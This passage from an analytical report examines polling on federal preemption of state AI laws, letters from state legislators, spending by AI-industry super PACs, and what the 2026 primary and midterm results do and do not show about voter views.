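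Common Sense Media headed a coalition of 77 organizations against the ban, and some of its questions were as leading as TechNet's. Eighty-one percent agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Seventy percent agreed that Congress shouldn't override state rules because that could roll back protections for children. Neither statement gave a reason to support the ban. The 59 percent figure is more useful, although some of those voters may have objected to putting an AI measure in a budget bill.

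The Institute for Family Studies, which has also campaigned against preemption, asked a plainer question in a June 2025 poll with YouGov. It asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported legislation that would "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Its report, *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025), found that 55 percent opposed the measure, 18 percent supported it and 27 percent were unsure. More than a third of the sample was strongly opposed, and Trump voters opposed the measure by over 20 points.

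This question has several advantages over TechNet's. It offered "not sure", gave no arguments, and asked about a measure that was before Congress. It didn't mention any federal replacement, but the moratorium had none. By the time the Institute published its results, senators had changed the measure so that states could keep regulating if they gave up certain federal funds. The word "block" was therefore accurate for the House version but too strong for the Senate's. The question also didn't mention the cost of conflicting laws, the main reason for the proposal.

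The Institute asked again in November, when House leaders were considering a new attempt. This time it asked about adding the provision to "a military spending bill", and 57 percent were against, 19 percent for and 24 percent unsure. The new wording described the plan correctly but mixed two issues, since a voter may dislike any unrelated addition to a defense bill.

The Institute overstated its results too. In its November summary, it claimed that majorities "across parties" rejected blocking states from regulating AI, but only 43 percent of Trump voters did, with 25 percent in favor and 32 percent unsure. It also counted a September poll as evidence of overwhelming opposition to preemption. In that poll, voters had to choose whether Congress should make chatbots safer for children or help the AI industry through measures such as preemption, and they chose child safety by nine to one. Few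 people would choose helping the industry over protecting children, and many who chose child safety might still accept some preemption.

YouGov's own one-question poll, *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025), had a much closer result. It covered 14,928 adults on November 26 and didn't mention a military bill. If YouGov listed the answers in its usual order, 34 percent supported the idea, 36 percent opposed it and 30 percent were unsure. The sample was too large for chance to explain why support was 15 points higher than in the Institute's poll that month. The Institute interviewed voters, while YouGov interviewed all adults, and the Institute's mention of military spending may have put some people off. The three-to-one margin that opponents of preemption cite depends on the wording and the sample, just as TechNet's 71 percent does.

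### Why people can want national rules and keep state laws

The most direct test of the two sets of polls took place in the same week as TechNet's November survey. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group that was fighting preemption, had Tavern Research poll 2,257 likely voters online on November 24 and 25. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), 34 percent preferred a single national standard under which "states should not be able to pass additional regulations beyond that", 53 percent preferred a minimum federal standard that states could add to, and 13 percent were unsure.

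Both of those answers include national rules. When voters could choose national rules and still keep state ones, support for a single national policy was less than half of what TechNet had found a day or two earlier. The samples and wording differ, so the gap isn't an exact measure, but it suggests that many people in TechNet's majority would let states go further.

Demand Progress's survey also has flaws. The group asked this question near the end, after telling respondents several times that Republicans were behind the plan to block state laws, and by then only 1,529 people were answering. That framing could have pushed Democrats away from the single standard and Republicans toward it. But before mentioning either party, the group had asked whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws. Fifty-two percent said yes and 35 percent said no, almost the same division as on the later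 question. The sample doesn't seem to have been unusually supportive of regulation either. On business in general, 45 percent worried that the government would regulate too much and 44 percent too little.

The table sets the main questions side by side, with the answer closer to the industry's position first.

| Poll | What respondents chose between | Result | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, June and November 2025 | One national development policy, or 50 state policies | 71% to 29% | Not offered |
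| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | The federal government or the states taking the lead | 52% to 15% | 33% |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Supporting or opposing a ten-year block on state regulation | 18% to 55% | 27% |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Supporting or opposing a block on state regulation in a military spending bill | 19% to 57% | 24% |
| YouGov, November 2025 | Supporting or opposing a federal block on state AI laws | 34% to 36% | 30% |
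| Demand Progress, November 2025 | One standard with no state additions, or a federal minimum that states may exceed | 34% to 53% | 13% |

Respondents prefer a national policy when the alternative is fifty states acting alone. But support for taking power away from the states ranges from 18 to 35 percent across polls, and opponents outnumber supporters in every one, though by only two points in YouGov's.

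Party differences also show that wanting the federal government to lead is separate from wanting it to block state laws. In the Annenberg survey, 57 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to lead. Yet Democrats were much more opposed to blocking the states, preferring the federal minimum to the single standard by 61 percent to 24 percent in Demand Progress's poll. Republicans were more receptive to the industry's position, but the 46 percent who preferred the single standard, against 38 percent for the federal minimum, still fell short of a majority.

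The industry's argument that a large state can end up making rules for everyone also has public support. In June, 63 percent of TechNet's respondents agreed that individual states shouldn't be able to control AI development for the rest of the country, and 18 percent disagreed. This is the closest TechNet came to asking about preemption, but people can resent living under California's rules and still want their own legislature to be free to act. Naming the large states evidently didn't make the argument more persuasive. In November, TechNet gave half its sample a version that named "large states like California or Texas", and 60 percent agreed while 23 percent disagreed, compared with 64 and 17 percent for the original wording.

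### Preemption in exchange for federal rules

By 2026 the proposals before Congress offered something in return for preemption, so polls about a moratorium alone no longer describe the choice very well. The June draft would have required reporting and third-party audits from frontier developers, and it would have protected whistleblowers (Samp, Tobey et al., 2026, *US Federal*). A voter who rejected the moratorium because it put nothing in place of state laws might accept that exchange.

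In November 2025, Demand Progress asked whether blocking state regulation would make sense alongside a federal standard that included transparency requirements for major AI companies. Fifty-six percent would still let states add their own rules, and 31 percent would block them. Republicans now leaned toward the states, by 44 percent to 40 percent. The offer of transparency thus won over hardly anyone, but the question came right after the one on a federal minimum, and people may have repeated the answer they had just given. Transparency is also a smaller concession than compulsory audits.

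No poll published in 2026 seems to have put the full bargain to voters. The nearest attempt came from the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of large technology companies, which worked with the firm PPP to poll the districts of the draft's two sponsors. The group's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 56 percent of 866 likely voters in Obernolte's California district opposed weakening the state's laws on catastrophic risk. In Trahan's Massachusetts district, 63 percent of 637 likely voters opposed weakening such laws.

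These figures show that state safety laws have defenders even in a district with a Republican representative, but they don't measure opinion of the bill, because the interviews took place in mid-May, before the sponsors released their draft. The results also concern "weakening" state laws rather than exchanging them for federal duties. That wording assumes the bill would reduce protection, while the sponsors would say that national audits strengthen it. The Massachusetts survey also covered technology executives' funding of Trump's ballroom, which has no bearing on the merits of preemption.

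Support for a federal takeover may also depend on who would run it. In December 2025 Morning Consult, TechNet's pollster, asked 1,800 registered voters on behalf of the Tech Oversight Project how much they trusted the Trump administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. In the Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), 55 percent answered "not a lot" or "not at all", and 36 percent had a great deal or a fair amount of trust. TechNet's November respondents had preferred Congress to the president by almost three to one. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws less than three weeks after TechNet's survey.

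## Letters from state legislators, campaign money and votes as evidence of support

Poll results on preemption depend heavily on wording, so both sides can look for other evidence of support. Opponents of preemption can cite letters signed by hundreds of state legislators, and the industry's super PACs can cite the many winning candidates they backed.

### The letters to Congress

In June 2025, 260 state legislators from all 50 states asked Congress to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. The group included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, an announcement from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). They objected that the moratorium would halt laws ranging from consumer transparency to protections for artists, and would keep states from responding to new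 problems as AI developed. A South Carolina Republican and a South Dakota Democrat led the letter, according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers urge Congress to reject AI regulation moratorium*. Forty state attorneys general had written to oppose the measure a month earlier.

In November 2025, 280 state legislators signed a second letter, which opposed adding preemption to the annual defense bill. The third letter came in June 2026, after the Great American AI Act draft appeared. Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) lists 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, from 42 states, as signers. The signers asked Congress to reject the draft's three-year preemption clause and to create comprehensive federal protections before overriding any state laws. They also expected technology companies to use the clause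 in court against state laws that the clause's sponsors never meant it to cover.

The party split is the most informative part of these letters. House Republicans wrote the moratorium, and 130 Republican state legislators publicly opposed it, so the opposition was bipartisan. The country has about 7,400 state legislators, and 260 is about 3.5 percent of them. Fifty-one people signed both June letters, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*, so roughly 410 signed at least one. The other legislators didn't necessarily favor preemption, and many may never have seen a letter. But because the signers selected themselves, their number can't be used to estimate what legislators in general think, let alone voters. The 40 attorneys general are stronger evidence in this respect, since they are most of the attorneys general in the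 country.

State officials also have their own reason to object to preemption, because it takes power away from them whatever their voters want. But they have to win elections, and few would publicly take a position they expected their constituents to dislike.

The signers didn't reject every kind of preemption. When ARI released the first letter, its president, Brad Carson, said Congress could reasonably debate preempting a targeted set of state laws if it also passed a federal framework. In 2026 the legislators complained that the draft offered no federal framework to replace state protections. They overstated this, since the draft included federal duties on catastrophic risk, but those duties wouldn't replace a state law against discriminatory AI.

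### Testing both sides for astroturfing

ARI assembled both June letters, as StateScoop reported. The industry could fairly call this an organized campaign, but it isn't an obvious case of astroturf. ARI announced the first letter under its own name, and Moore's office acknowledged that the group had helped write the one from 2026. The signers are publicly identifiable elected officials, and nothing suggests that ARI paid them.

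ARI's own funding is harder to assess. It describes itself as a nonprofit that advocates for policy in the public interest, and its announcement didn't list its funders. Carson, ARI's president, also leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of the Public First network, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' political spending. Public First didn't exist at the time of the first letter. By the third, Carson was helping to run the Anthropic-backed network, and Moore's announcement didn't mention it. This doesn't mean that Anthropic paid for the letter, but knowing about Carson's role would have helped readers judge it.

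Public First also has undisclosed donors. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) explains that the group's nonprofit, Public First Action, has received $40 million from Anthropic and doesn't have to name its other donors. The nonprofit has passed about $24 million to the network's three super PACs. But Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). If that condition covers the full $40 million, the $24 million must have come from undisclosed donors. Build American AI is no more open about its donors.

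Leading the Future discloses more about its donors because super PACs must report them. Koltai found that $125 million had come from Greg and Anna Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Money from so few wealthy donors shows how much they care about AI policy, not how many Americans agree with them.

Leading the Future does conceal whom it pays. In May 2026 the watchdog Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) against two of the network's super PACs, Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. The watchdog accuses each of routing payments through a shell company, according to *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026). Think Big had paid 96.8 percent of its money to one new company, and American Mission had paid 94.4 percent to another, according to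 Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. Both companies were registered in Delaware on the same date and list mail centers as their official locations, Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

By late October the total had passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's investigation for The Intercept. The companies billed for ad production, media placement, consulting and other work, so outsiders can't tell which firms did it. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. The FEC lacks the quorum to act on the complaint, and nobody has established that the network broke the law. The arrangement is a transparency problem, but it hides contractors rather than sponsors, so it adds little evidence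 that the industry has faked public support.

In an analysis for the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that ads from AI-funded political networks often don't mention AI. One ad funded by Leading the Future praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also tailored their messages to each party's voters. The ads name their sponsors, but viewers can't tell from names like "American Mission" or "Defending Our Values" that AI money is involved.

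Some ads did argue about AI policy. An early ad against the New York candidate Alex Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station in Ohio. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm ran ads urging policymakers to protect children, jobs and intellectual property by writing AI standards that let American companies win (described in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Even these ads promoted federal protection, which is popular, rather than the removal of state laws.

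When a candidate wins after ads about MAGA, the win does not show that voters support the candidate's position on AI. The networks would presumably have advertised their positions on AI more if they thought those positions would win votes.

### How much the AI groups spent

Published totals of campaign money for the 2026 elections range from about $50 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives the largest total, which combines the cryptocurrency and AI industries. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes about $170 million of that to crypto groups. The remaining $80 million or so for AI matches the $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats reported in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026).

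| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together | White |
| $125 million | Money Leading the Future raised from its main donors, not all of it spent | Koltai |
| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs on House and Senate races | Stan |
| $52 million | Leading the Future's payments, including $40 million in transfers to its own affiliates | Koltai |
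| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries | Sledge |

Adding Leading the Future's payments to those of Think Big and American Mission would count the same $40 million twice. Including announced plans would also overstate the total. Wilkins reports in *Groups Set Up to Shill AI and Data Centers* that Meta's super PAC aimed to spend $65 million on state-level candidates, and that Innovation Council Action, a group backed by Trump's adviser David Sacks, planned to spend at least $100 million. Those figures are targets, and the congressional total doesn't include state races.

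The AI networks spent most of their money before the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White reported that nearly three-quarters of crypto and AI money had gone to competitive races, but that figure includes more than $64 million that the crypto industry spent on the Ohio Senate race.

### What voters think of candidates with AI backing

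In an April 2026 poll conducted for Politico by Public First, a polling firm unrelated to the super PAC network, respondents chose between hypothetical candidates with different backers. They were much less likely to pick a candidate backed by a group seeking looser AI rules than one backed by a group seeking stricter rules (*Poll: Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms*, Politico, 2026). A general dislike of outside money can't explain this result, because both candidates had it. The article doesn't give percentages, so the size of the gap is unclear.

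In a statement for the same article, Leading the Future spokesman Jesse Hunt repeated the network's argument about the patchwork and China without disputing the poll.

Real voters rarely have the information that Politico gave its respondents. Only 9 percent of Americans in the same poll had heard of Leading the Future, while 48 percent had heard of the National Rifle Association. So AI money could be unpopular and still help candidates, as long as their opponents don't make an issue of it.

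An October poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio is weaker evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had backed them. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), the progressive firm Data for Progress conducted the poll for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers that wants tougher AI rules. People often use such questions to express disapproval, even if they would never have voted for the candidate anyway.

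### The primaries

By July 2026, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only one. The two networks disagree about AI regulation, so voters' agreement with their views can't explain both records. They more likely did well because they often chose candidates who were already going to win.

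White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which lets a super PAC reward friendly politicians and improve its win rate at low cost. She documents it most fully for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future modeled itself on. In 2026 Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of frontier models, sought the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, while Leading the Future put more than $8.1 million into opposing him, according to Stan. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

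Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the result is weak evidence of what voters think of AI rules. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the district's Democrats weren't choosing between regulation and the industry's agenda. The side that spent more also lost, so it is hard to attribute the outcome to money alone. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that candidates who favored safety regulation were "far from silenced" after that day's primaries, and Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

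In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White argues that the super PACs were largely sending a message to other politicians who might take a position on AI regulation. If so, changing voters' minds may not have been the main purpose of the spending, and it could succeed by frightening legislators even where the public disagrees with the industry. A candidate's silence on AI would then be poor evidence of what voters in the district want.

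### The November elections

The industry did badly in the few competitive races it entered in November. In those races, it spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support her, by Stan's count, or nearly $4.1 million by White's. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

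Public First's own record was mixed, although it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In Colorado's 8th district, it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel. But in Alabama's 2nd district, it had put $960,000 into the primary campaign of Rhett Marques, a Republican who then lost in November. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost, according to a Fortune tally reported by Stan.

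White lists nine competitive races in which the side backed by crypto or AI super PACs lost. In all nine, a Democrat beat a Republican. The simplest explanation is that 2026 was a very good year for Democrats, who won control of Congress. A national swing against Trump's party could have produced all nine losses even if no voter had thought about AI. Researchers can't isolate the effect of AI by counting wins and losses; they would have to compare Republicans who had AI backing with similar Republicans who didn't.

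Votes on data centers offer a more direct test. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, according to Stan. A national swing toward one party is a much less convincing explanation for that result. But such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already organized, so the 41 communities probably aren't typical. The measures also concern a different subject, since someone may vote against a data center because of noise, water use or electricity bills and have no opinion about whether Congress should override California's AI safety law.

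### How much voters care about AI

Even strong majorities for regulation may have little effect on elections if few people consider the issue when they decide how to vote. In an April 2026 survey, Puck (2026) found that 3 percent of voters named AI as the biggest or second-biggest issue facing the country, compared with 46 percent for the cost of living. *What the public really thinks about AI* cites two polls from late 2025 with similar results. In an AP-NORC poll, only 3 percent mentioned technology, AI or social media among five priorities for the government, and in a Navigator survey, 7 percent ranked AI among their top five issues.

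AI's low salience as a voting issue helps the industry, because a politician can oppose popular AI rules without losing many votes. It also makes the election results harder to use as evidence for either side, because most voters probably chose candidates for other reasons.

These figures may understate AI's influence by November, because the surveys predate most of the general-election campaign and a voter who blames data centers for a higher electricity bill might well answer "cost of living". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. South Carolina is a plausible example, given how Andrews attacked Graham, although we can't tell from her victory alone how many votes the issue moved.
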